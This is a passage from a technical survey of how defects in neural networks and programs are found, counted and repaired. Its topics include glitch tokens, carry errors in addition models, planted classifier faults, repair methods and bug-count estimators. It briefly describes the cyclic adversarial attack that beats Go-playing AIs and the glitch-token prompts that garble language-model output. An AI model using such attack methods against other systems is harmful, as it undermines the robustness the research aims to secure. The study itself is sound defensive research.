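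failure ratio = misread training images with the concept / all training images with the concept.

Suppose that 400 training images match "snow" and the network misreads 60 of them, or 15%. Snowy images deserve attention if the network misreads 2% of all images, but not if its overall error rate is also 15%. Even a high error rate on snowy images doesn't prove that snow is the cause, since those images may also tend to be dark.

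Slices are easier to act on than clusters because each has a failure rate and often a name. But their failure counts can't be added together, since one input can belong to several slices. If 30 misread photographs each belong to "snow", "dusk" and "partly covered sign", adding the three counts gives 90 failures for those 30 photographs.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can make sense of the groups. They showed 15 people 40 slices from two slice discovery methods and asked them to work out where an object detection network was doing badly. The methods helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants had difficulty forming a hypothesis from a set of pictures. A slice of images that a program groups as similar may suggest several descriptions to a person, each covering a different set of further images. With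 15 participants, the study provides little evidence about how large the benefit is.

### Types of failure in language models

Failures of language models are often easier to describe in words than misread images are, so researchers tend to sort them by hand into named types. Their usual check is whether different people choose the same type for the same failure. *Cohen's kappa* measures this agreement and corrects it for luck:

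kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two people agree on 90% of failures and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to systems in which several copies of a language model work on a task together. From records of these systems at work, the researchers identified 14 types of failure in three broad groups: the design of the system, misunderstandings between the copies, and poor checking of the result. Human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.88, and a language model assigning the same types agreed with them at 0.77.

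These high agreement values show that people can learn to apply the 14 labels consistently, though the annotators reached theirs after repeatedly discussing and revising the definitions. But a consistent method can still miscount defects. Stack hashing always gives the same hash for the same crash, yet it counted 595 bugs instead of nine.

A type also covers failures in many systems, so it is not a defect of any one of them. Two systems may both stop before finishing a task, one because of a badly worded instruction and the other because of how its model was trained. An engineer can correct the instruction in a minute, but the second system's model needs further training. The number of types depends mainly on how finely the researchers divided the failures, and a system that fails a tenth as often as another can still show all 14 types.

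## Tracing a defect to its cause and testing a repair

Grouping failures gives an engineer a list of suspected defects. Two further tests can confirm that a group comes from one defect. First, something inside the program or network must explain every failure in the group. Second, removing it must fix all of those failures and break nothing that worked before, so that the repaired version is more correct as Diallo and colleagues define it. The failures of the program that doubles x instead of squaring it pass both tests. The doubling explains every wrong remainder, and replacing it with squaring corrects them all without changing any right answers.

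Aghababaeyan and colleagues partly attempted the second test when they retrained a network on a cluster of misread images, but they skipped the first. A few kinds of network failure come much closer to passing these tests.

### Tokens a model has hardly seen

A language model reads text through a *tokenizer*, a separate program that cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary with *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text until the vocabulary is large enough. The model then trains on a much larger body of text. If a string was common in the sample but hardly occurs in the training text, the model may have a token in its vocabulary that it has rarely or never seen. A prompt containing such a *glitch token* can produce invented or garbled answers. A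 well-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, with a space in front, from the vocabulary of OpenAI's early model GPT-2.

This cause leaves a trace in the weights. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called its *embedding*, and in most models training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use *weight decay*, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step. The embedding of an unused token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this into a method of detection:

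1. Set aside tokens that prompts can't test, such as fragments of a single character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces.
2. Rank the others by the length of their input embedding, shortest first.
3. Take the first 2% and give the model prompts that make it repeat each token. If the token's probability stays below 1% in all of these prompts, it is a confirmed glitch token.

Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, so every training step changes all of them and their length is less informative. For these models, the researchers average the embeddings of some tokens that are known to be unused. They then rank every other token by how closely its embedding e points in the direction of this average u:

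distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|).

They checked the method on OLMo, a model with public training data. The rankings closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. When the researchers prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens instead of the first 2%, they confirmed 191 glitch tokens, compared with 175 from the shortlist. The shortlist therefore finds about nine in ten. Their results for other models vary widely:

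| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

(The paper gives both 175 and 178 for OLMo.) The first two rows are good evidence for the cause. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, which was trained on the same text as GPT-NeoX. OLMo was trained on different text and has almost eighteen times as many glitch tokens. The two models also differ in other ways, but Land and Bartolo found more direct evidence in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, by tracing individual tokens to their origin. Several came from a single document that demonstrates very long variable names in Java.

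The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low. Five out of six tokens on its shortlist were glitch tokens, so the tokens just below the 2% cutoff are likely to include many more.

Glitch tokens come closer to a countable set of defects than most failures of a network do, because the vocabulary is finite and an engineer can test every entry. But the total depends on the test. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabulary, spell it, and count its characters. They count a token as a glitch if the model fails any of the three tasks:

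| Tasks that a normal token must pass | Glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B | Glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 |
| Repetition and spelling | 16,579 | 13,488 |
| Repetition, spelling and length | 22,026 | 15,878 |

Land and Bartolo's method could not give such totals, since it tests only 2,540 tokens of a vocabulary this size. It is also less clear that the tokens on the longer lists fail for a single reason. A model may fail to count the letters in a token it has seen millions of times, because it reads the token as one unit. Tang and colleagues reply that over 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so models don't simply lack the ability to count characters. This suggests that the failing tokens differ from the rest in some way, but the difference need not be a lack of training.

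Even people who agree on what causes glitch tokens could count them in two ways. An engineer can work around one glitch token without touching the others, so each would be a separate defect under the CVE Program's rule, which counts bugs separately if they can be fixed independently. Alternatively, they could all count as one defect, a tokenizer built from text that poorly matched the model's training data.

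### Carrying the one

The cause of a defect is easier to examine in small networks that add whole numbers, because a computer can generate any number of sums with their correct answers. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both. These models write an answer from left to right, so they have to account for every carry before writing the first digit. People avoid this by adding from right to left and passing each carry to the next column.

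According to the researchers, a model with a single layer uses a shortcut. In each column it adds the two digits and keeps the last digit of the result. It then adds 1 if the column to the right reaches 10 by itself. This works for 045 + 046, but the model answers 555 + 446 with 0901:

| Column | Sum of the digits | Does the column to the right reach 10 by itself? | Digit by the shortcut | Correct digit |
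|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | No (5 + 4 = 9) | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | No (5 + 4 = 9) | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | Yes (5 + 6 = 11) | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | – | 1 | 1 |

The tens add up to only 9, but the carry from the units raises them to 10, and the same then happens to the hundreds. The shortcut doesn't account for this chain of carries.

The explanation fits the example but can't be complete. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more, so the shortcut would fail on about 17% of sums if all five-digit numbers were equally likely. But the single-layer model failed on only 12,621 of a million sums, or about 1.3%.

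An earlier paper describes a better shortcut. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that if the column to the right adds up to exactly 9, their single-layer model also checks the column after that. It can then work out 45 + 55 but not 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two nines. This rule fails when a column that reaches 10 by itself has two nines immediately to its left. In a five-digit sum, that pattern can start in three places, so the expected failure rate is

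3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35%.

This is close to the measured 1.3%, assuming the test sums were evenly distributed. The cause therefore predicts which sums fail and roughly how many. Quirke and Barez also trained a second model from different random starting weights, and it had the same weakness.

To repair the defect, Quirke and colleagues trained the single-layer model on more sums with long cascades. This made training faster but didn't lower the final error. Adding *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text, didn't help either. The smallest design that greatly reduced the error had two layers with three attention heads each. Two-layer models that added numbers of 5 to 13 digits failed on at most three sums in a million.

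The researchers found that the accurate models sort each column into one of three classes: it certainly produces a carry, it certainly doesn't, or it is uncertain because its digits add up to 9. An uncertain column produces a carry only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 446, the units certainly produce a carry and the tens and hundreds are uncertain, so all three columns produce a carry and the first digit of the sum is 1.

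So the cascades have a common cause, but nobody removed it from the failing network. The researchers instead trained a different network without it, which is closer to rewriting a program than to patching it.

The accurate models also show why causes can be hard to locate. The usual method, *ablation*, disables one part at a time and checks whether the answers get worse. In the models the researchers examined most closely, several attention heads deliver the same carry, so disabling any one of them has little effect. A map based on such tests can therefore leave out parts that matter as a group. For one model that both adds and subtracts, the researchers kept only the parts on the map. Addition still worked 89% of the time, but subtraction worked about half the time or less. After they restored about ten missing parts, subtraction worked at least 94% of the time.

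Larger models may work differently. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, also found a separate carrying step in small models, and suggestive evidence of the same step in three language models with seven billion weights each. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about the largest models, but point to research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to combine memorised tables with rough estimates of size.

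### Defects planted on purpose

Researchers can also plant a defect and then check whether a method finds it. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) planted eight faults, each in a different image classifier. For one, they collected several hundred photographs of castles and palaces, labelled every building under a cloudy sky "castle" and every building under a clear sky "palace", and trained a classifier on them. They confirmed that the classifier had learned this bias by testing it on two small sets of further images, one that followed the bias and one that reversed it.

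To find the faults, they used a second network that generates pictures. It produced a palace that the classifier recognised, and an algorithm then adjusted the generator's internal values until the classifier answered "castle". If the sky had become noticeably cloudier, the test had revealed the planted fault. The researchers judged this by eye, for 200 tests per network:

| The classifier wrongly relies on | Tests that reveal it, first label to second | Tests that reveal it, second label to first |
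|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak colours (alp or volcano) | 94% | 88% |
| Clear or cloudy sky (palace or castle) | 67% | 73% |
| Leaves or no leaves (orange or lemon) | 69% | 11% |
| Handle on the right or left (coffee mug or cup) | 15% | 16% |
| Direction of the slope (screwdriver or ballpoint pen) | 21% | 9% |

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures. The generator may be bad at making the relevant change, since it has probably seen few lemons surrounded by leaves. Or the classifier may have learned something that correlates with the planted feature. For instance, a cloudy sky is also greyer and less blue, and the training images might not distinguish between these cues. In that case, even the people who planted the fault don't know exactly what it is. To interpret a figure like 9%, we would also want to know how often the same change appears in tests of an unbiased classifier.

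When the researchers applied the method to EfficientNet-B4, then one of the most accurate image classifiers, they easily generated at least 200 failures for each pair of classes. These failures did not reveal any simple reliance on a feature such as the sky. The researchers expect that most of the patterns a classifier uses do not correspond to human concepts. If so, failures could have a common cause that nobody can name.

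They also wanted to show that their failures came from different faults than ordinary adversarial examples do. Their criterion was that two failures indicate the same fault if one fix would cure both. As the fix, they used training against small changes to pixels, and they gave both kinds of test to two classifiers that other researchers had trained this way:

| Tests made for EfficientNet-B4 | Correct answers, first trained classifier | Correct answers, second trained classifier |
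|---|---|---|
| Small changes to pixels | 56% | 53% |
| Changes made through the generator | 27% | 24% |

The criterion is sensible, but the experiment doesn't quite apply it. The two trained classifiers differ from EfficientNet-B4 in both design and weights, so they aren't repaired versions of it and might have passed some of the tests without any special training. When the tests were made for ResNet50, which has the same design as the trained classifiers, the gap shrank to about ten percentage points. The results suggest that the causes are at least partly different, but don't show how many there are.

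### Suspicious neurons

For programs, engineers can narrow down the location of a fault by comparing which lines run in failing tests and which run in successful ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this idea to the units of a network, also called neurons. They count a neuron as active if its output exceeds a threshold, and then calculate how suspicious it is. One of their formulas, called Tarantula, is

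suspiciousness = F / (F + S),

where F is the share of failed tests in which the neuron was active and S is the same share for successful tests. A neuron that is active in 80% of failures and 20% of successes scores 0.8. One that is equally active in both scores 0.5.

In a program, a line that didn't run in a failing test usually can't have caused that failure, but a neuron below the activation threshold may still pass on a value that affects the output. Eniser and colleagues accept that a wrong answer normally comes from many neurons together and that finding a single defective one has limited value, so their method returns the k most suspicious neurons. The user chooses k, so the length of the list isn't a count of defects.

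They then altered correctly classified images to make the suspicious neurons more active, and the network misclassified many of the altered images. This shows that the neurons influence the output, as properly trained neurons would too, but not that they caused the original failures. Testing that would require changing these neurons and seeing whether the failures disappear.

Later researchers improved the search for suspect parts more than the evidence that those parts cause the defect. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that *DeepFault* ignores the connections between neurons and needs an arbitrary threshold. They trace paths through several layers and report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for *DeepFault*. Any method that scores parts one by one has a further problem, because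 a part may matter only as a member of a group, as with the redundant attention heads in the addition models.

### Repairing glitch tokens

Glitch tokens have a fairly well-understood cause, which makes them a good case for the second test. One simple repair is to delete the merge rule that produces the token. The tokenizer then stops one step earlier and gives the model smaller, more familiar pieces. Tang and colleagues did this for all the glitch tokens of two models at once. Their percentages correspond to these approximate numbers:

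| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before the repair | 22,000 | 29,500 |
| Cured | 8,100 | 12,000 |
| Normal tokens that became glitch tokens | 10,300 | 14,200 |
| Glitch tokens after the repair | 24,300 | 31,600 |

The repair did more harm than good because tokens share merge rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Without the merge rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three pieces and the model can no longer handle it properly.

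*GlitchPatch*, the researchers' own method, runs after the tokenizer and replaces only the glitch tokens that remain in the text, without changing the rules. For each one, it searches the whole vocabulary for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, tests up to eight on the model, and keeps the best if it passes further tests. On average, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens in the ten models. No normal token got worse, and none could have, because the model's input changes only when the text contains a glitch token.

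When a text contains a glitch token, the repaired system may fail on a few inputs that it used to get right. This is because the selection penalises a replacement that fails a prompt on which the original token succeeded, but doesn't always reject it. A token that passes the three tasks can also still cause errors in use. In tests of five models on questions, copying and code that contained glitch tokens, the repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%.

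In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no replacement because no sequence of normal tokens spells them. *GlitchPatch* keeps the tokens it does repair from causing failures, but their poorly trained embeddings remain in the model. Mozilla's frozen prototypes likewise prevent failures without removing the faults.

Other repairs change what happens inside the model. GlitchProber corrects the outputs of certain neurons while the model runs, GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal tokens, and GlitchCleaner trains a small additional component that switches on for glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues, who had also developed GlitchEdit, compared all four methods:

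| Method | Glitch tokens cured, ten models together | Normal tokens newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 63,614 | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | 154,382 | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | 185,940 | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | 225,197 | 0 |

The three internal methods had small side effects in tests. GlitchCleaner broke one normal token for about every 260 glitch tokens it cured, and none of the methods lowered average scores on four general tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming by more than 0.18 percentage points. The true side effects may be larger, because an average score can stay almost the same while some answers improve and others get worse, and the token tests cover single tokens rather than ordinary conversations. The methods also left many glitch tokens uncured. On average, GlitchProber cured only 25% of a model's glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 58% and GlitchCleaner 71%.

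### Repairs with a guarantee

Some methods can prove that a repair works on chosen inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur replace a network with two linked copies. One keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The other calculates the output, and the repair changes the weights in one of its layers. Since these changes can't switch any unit on or off, the output depends linearly on the changed weights. Each requirement on the output is then a linear inequality, and a standard technique called *linear programming* finds the smallest change that meets them all, if one exists.

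The single-unit network with weights of 1.8 and 2.2 and a threshold of 3 is simple enough to show what the guarantee covers. Suppose an engineer wants it to answer "yes" for (1, 0.54), which it gets wrong, and to keep answering "no" for (0.44, 1). If v and w are the new weights, the requirements are

v + 0.54w > 3 and 0.44v + w ≤ 3.

Weights of 1.83 and 2.18 meet both:

| Input | Correct answer | Before the repair | After the repair |
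|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.54) | Yes | 2.988, no | 3.007, yes |
| (0.44, 1) | No | 2.992, no | 2.985, no |
| (0.749, 0.749) | No | 2.996, no | 3.003, yes |

The repair works for the two chosen inputs but causes an error on a third that nobody had listed. Choosing the smallest possible change to the weights doesn't prevent this, because even a tiny change can put inputs near the boundary on the wrong side. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the loss of accuracy on other inputs *drawdown* and measure it separately.

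For networks with linear pieces, they can also guarantee correct answers throughout a polytope, because it is enough to check the corners within each piece. If the engineer requires correct answers throughout both wedges of the single-unit network, the smallest change sets both weights to 2, which makes the network correct everywhere. But the engineer has to know the wedges first, and nobody can map the failures of a large network this way.

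### Regressions after an update

Developers more often replace a whole model with a better one. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) use the term *negative flip* for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal these flips. Suppose an old model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and a new one classifies 850 correctly. The new model may have fixed 50 errors and introduced none, or fixed 90 and introduced 40. In the second case, a customer whose software relied on one of the 40 answers that are now wrong has a new problem, even though the model is more accurate overall.

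Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right. Using several networks together as the old model reduces the flips further. A developer who counts corrected images as fixed defects should also count negative flips as new ones, because otherwise each of two models could appear to have fixed defects in the other.

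A repair can also stop every known failure without fixing the cause. Programs that play the board game Go far better than any human have lost to opponents using a strategy called the cyclic attack. The attacker lets the program surround a group of stones with a ring of the program's stones, and the program fails to detect in time that it is about to lose the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically to beat the defended program.

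Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again versions of the cyclic attack, so counting each one as a new defect and each blocked attack as a fix would be misleading. Their similarity suggests a shared cause that the defences left in place, but doesn't identify it. The different network design makes a cause specific to one design less likely. Training data, the way these programs learn, and a general difficulty with ring-shaped groups could all play a part.

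### When patches to programs fail

Ordinary programs often fail the second test too. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined repairs to bugs that had reached users of four large operating systems. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs they sampled were incorrect. For bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations, 39% of repairs were incorrect. These percentages can't be compared directly with the figures for glitch tokens, because they give the share of repairs that contain a mistake, whereas deleting merge rules was a single large repair that broke between 6% and 10% of each model's normal tokens.

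A repair that causes new problems is easier to undo in a program than in a network that has undergone ordinary retraining. Mozilla's engineers could withdraw and narrow their first attempt to freeze the prototypes without losing their other work on the browser. *GlitchPatch* allows something similar because it stores each replacement as a separate entry in a table, and deleting one doesn't affect the others. After ordinary retraining, a developer can restore the old weights, but this also brings back every failure that the retraining fixed. The new weights contain no separate part for each correction, so there is no simple way to undo only the harmful ones.

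## Estimating how many defects have not been found

Engineers who have repaired every known defect may still want to know how many are left. That number is "unobservable", as Petrov and colleagues put it, because testers see only the effects of errors. Every estimate is based on the defects already found, so it needs an assumption about how the undiscovered ones resemble them.

### Planted bugs and second testers

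In *fault seeding*, an engineer plants bugs in a program. Suppose she plants 50, and testers who don't know where they are find 40 of them along with 80 genuine bugs. The testers found 80% of the planted bugs. If they also found 80% of the genuine ones, the program had 100 genuine bugs, and 20 have not been found.

Estimating from planted bugs works only if genuine bugs are as easy to find. Planted bugs tend to be simple changes, such as a wrong operator, while genuine ones have survived earlier testing, so the estimate is probably too low. Even the number of planted bugs is uncertain, since eight changes to a program don't necessarily make eight bugs. Dunn and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers, and some were far easier to reveal than others. An engineer wouldn't know which of these the genuine faults resemble.

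*Capture and recapture* needs no planted bugs. Ecologists use it to count fish: they mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. With software, two testers search the same program separately. Suppose the first finds 30 bugs, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second tester found 18 of the first tester's 30, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the bugs, the total is

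30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the testers have found 36 different bugs, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that the testers work independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and each tester has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average, each tester finds 26 bugs and the lists share 17. The estimate is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40, which is far too low because the easy bugs increase the overlap between the lists.

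The estimate also depends on when two reports count as the same bug. *STELLAR* (2026), an automated search for failures in a navigation assistant based on a language model, gives an informal example. The researchers sorted its failures into nine types and asked an expert who had tested such systems for seven years which ones he knew. He had often seen six and had never seen two. He knew the remaining type only from other contexts, such as an English speaker pronouncing German street names the English way. The earlier testing had therefore found six or seven of the nine types, depending on whether that counts as the same type, which suggests that it had found about 67% or 78% of all types.

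### Models with and without a total

*Reliability growth models* use the times at which failures occur. The Jelinski–Moranda model, one of the earliest, assumes that a program starts with N bugs and that engineers remove one after each failure. After n removals,

failure rate = φ × (N − n),

where φ is the failure rate that each bug contributes. Engineers don't know φ or N, so they choose the values that best fit the observed gaps between failures. *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* warns that conclusions from the model have limited applicability, but considers it useful for getting a basic idea of a program's reliability.

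John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto proposed a model in 1984 that has no N. In their model, the failure rate falls by a fixed percentage with each expected failure, not by a fixed amount. It never reaches zero, so the expected number of failures grows without limit, although more and more slowly. Both models can describe the same program at first. Suppose it fails 0.2 times an hour to begin with, and the first repair lowers that rate by 5%:

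| Hours of testing | Expected failures, Jelinski–Moranda with 20 bugs | Expected failures, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 90 |

After 50 hours, no engineer could tell from the failures which model is right. One model implies that about 12 bugs remain, and the other gives no total. An engineer who reports that 12 bugs are left is therefore assuming that a total exists.

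The Jelinski–Moranda model also assumes that all bugs cause failures equally often, whereas some of the defects in Adams's IBM data caused failures thousands of times as often as others. The bugs that cause the most failures appear first, and removing them lowers the failure rate so much that the program seems almost free of bugs. Petrov and colleagues point out that errors can also compensate for each other, so correcting one may make the program work worse.

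### A limit that needs only the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, approached the problem from the other side. They assumed that engineers already have an estimate of the number of faults and asked how unreliable the program could still be after a given time in use. Their theory makes three assumptions:

1. Removing one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures.
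2. The inputs keep coming from the same distribution, so each fault has a constant failure rate λ.
3. Engineers find and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

A fault with rate λ survives T hours without causing a failure with probability e^(−λT). It can cause trouble later only if it survives, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is

λ × e^(−λT).

A fault with a high rate has almost certainly gone by then, and one with a low rate matters little even if it is still there. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. At that point, the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For T = 10,000 hours:

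| One failure from this fault every | Chance that the fault survives | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

No fault can contribute more than the one in the second row, whatever its rate. The expected failure rate of a program that started with N faults is therefore at most

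N/(eT).

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, this gives 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which is one failure every 272 hours.

The program reaches this limit only if all 100 faults have the worst rate. If their rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the expected rate is about 0.0009 per hour, roughly a quarter of the limit. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with test records of three programs written for the same task, which together contained 31 known faults. Most of the observed times between failures were longer than the minimum the theory predicts. They later derived a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed.

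All of this depends on N, the number of faults. Suppose a program has a million faults and each causes a failure once in 100 million hours. The program fails once every 100 hours. After 10,000 hours, engineers have seen about 100 failures, traced nearly every one to a different fault and removed those faults. The failure rate has fallen from 0.01 to 0.009999 per hour. The limit for a million faults is about 37 failures per hour, which is correct but too high to be useful. Without a limit on N, there is no limit on the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case in which a program contains infinitely many infinitely small faults, so testing and correction leave its failure rate unchanged.

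Engineers can guess N for a program from its size and from experience with similar programs, but nobody has comparable experience with the number of faults in a network, or an agreed way to count them. The first assumption also fails, since retraining a network to correct one failure changes its answers elsewhere. The theory can allow for some bad repairs, because a new fault that appears at time c contributes at most 1/(e(T − c)), which shrinks as T grows. But if engineers keep retraining the network, they may keep adding faults, and T − c starts from zero for each one.

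### Testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a different set of methods from ecology to software testing. An ecologist who has caught 5,000 insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the sample missed. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and some property of the program's run, such as its path through the code, as the insect's species. He argues that the rare species in a sample contain almost all the information about the missing ones.

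The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next input belongs to a new species. If n inputs arrived in random order, the last one was a discovery exactly when no other input belongs to its species. The number of such inputs is f₁, the number of species seen once, so the estimated chance is

f₁/n.

The *Chao1 estimate* gives the total number of species. It also uses f₂, the number of species seen twice. Suppose that all the rare species are equally common and that each turns up m times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : m : m²/2, which means that the number of unseen species is f₁²/(2f₂). Adding the S species already seen gives

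S + f₁²/(2f₂).

If the rare species aren't equally common, the true total tends to be higher, so Böhme describes Chao1 as a lower bound.

He tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a program library that reads images, using the fuzzer AFL:

| Running time | Inputs | Paths found | Chao1 estimate of all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | About 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,100 | About 5,200 |
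| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, AFL had taken 447 paths once and 70 twice, so the estimated chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours, that chance was below 1 in a million. None of the inputs crashed the program. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

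The estimated total is less reliable. By the end of the week, AFL had found more paths than the total estimated after one day. The method assumes that each species keeps the same chance of turning up, but AFL reuses inputs that led to new paths, so these chances change as it runs. Böhme expects the change to slow over time. His estimates also cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so they exclude bugs that none of those inputs trigger.

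### Four totals for the same failures

Anyone who sorts a network's failures into groups can use the same formulas. Suppose an engineer has 200 failing inputs in 40 groups, of which 15 contain one failure and eight contain two. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is 15/200, or 7.5%, and the Chao1 estimate is 40 + 15²/16, or about 54 groups. A colleague sorts the same 200 inputs more finely and gets 90 groups. The table also includes the two extremes:

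| Groups | With one failure | With two failures | Chance that the next failure is of a new type | Chao1 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 40 | 15 | 8 | 7.5% | 54 |
| 90 | 55 | 15 | 27.5% | 191 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 20,100 |

(In the last row, f₂ is zero, so Chao1 uses f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 instead.) The network and its failures are the same in every row. The estimate magnifies differences in grouping, because a finer grouping mostly creates small groups, and the formulas depend on those. A claim that a network has 191 defects therefore means little without the grouping rule and the source of the inputs. The colleague could claim only that the network probably has at least 191 types of failure, by this rule and for inputs like these.

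The estimate depends on how failures are grouped. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping items by wording counts paraphrases separately, which inflates the number of items seen once and therefore the Good–Turing estimate. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), researchers testing an in-car assistant merged related clusters of failures on the advice of an expert from BMW. This left six types of failure, such as changing a setting that nobody had mentioned or confirming a change that the assistant had not made. If they had kept two of the merged clusters separate, they would have counted seven types from the same failures.

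Some grouping methods make the estimates unusable. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, for instance, delete isolated failures before they count clusters. Every remaining group then has more than one failure, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0% however many types are missing.

With a small sample, Chao1 can also give far too low a total even when the Good–Turing estimate is accurate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% that the researchers assume to be the true figure. They model that 21% as 21 further answers with a chance of 1% each, which makes 27 possible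 answers in all, but Chao1 gives 6 + 9/4, or about 8.

A single answer can also change the estimate a lot. If one answer had been "Norway" instead of a repeat of "Iran", five answers would have occurred once and only one would have occurred twice. The Chao1 estimate would then have been 7 + 25/2, or 19.5. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimated chance of seeing something new towards 50% when most items have been seen only once. This makes the estimates steadier, but it can't supply the missing information.

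Böhme's framework also requires the same input to belong to the same species every time, but a chatbot may answer a question well five times and badly the sixth. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that some prompts with no failures in five attempts did fail in further attempts. For programs with random behaviour, Böhme treats the random choices as part of the input. For a chatbot, one input would then be a prompt together with one series of random choices, and a prompt that passed five times would count as five inputs out of a vast number.

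### Sparse or dense vulnerabilities

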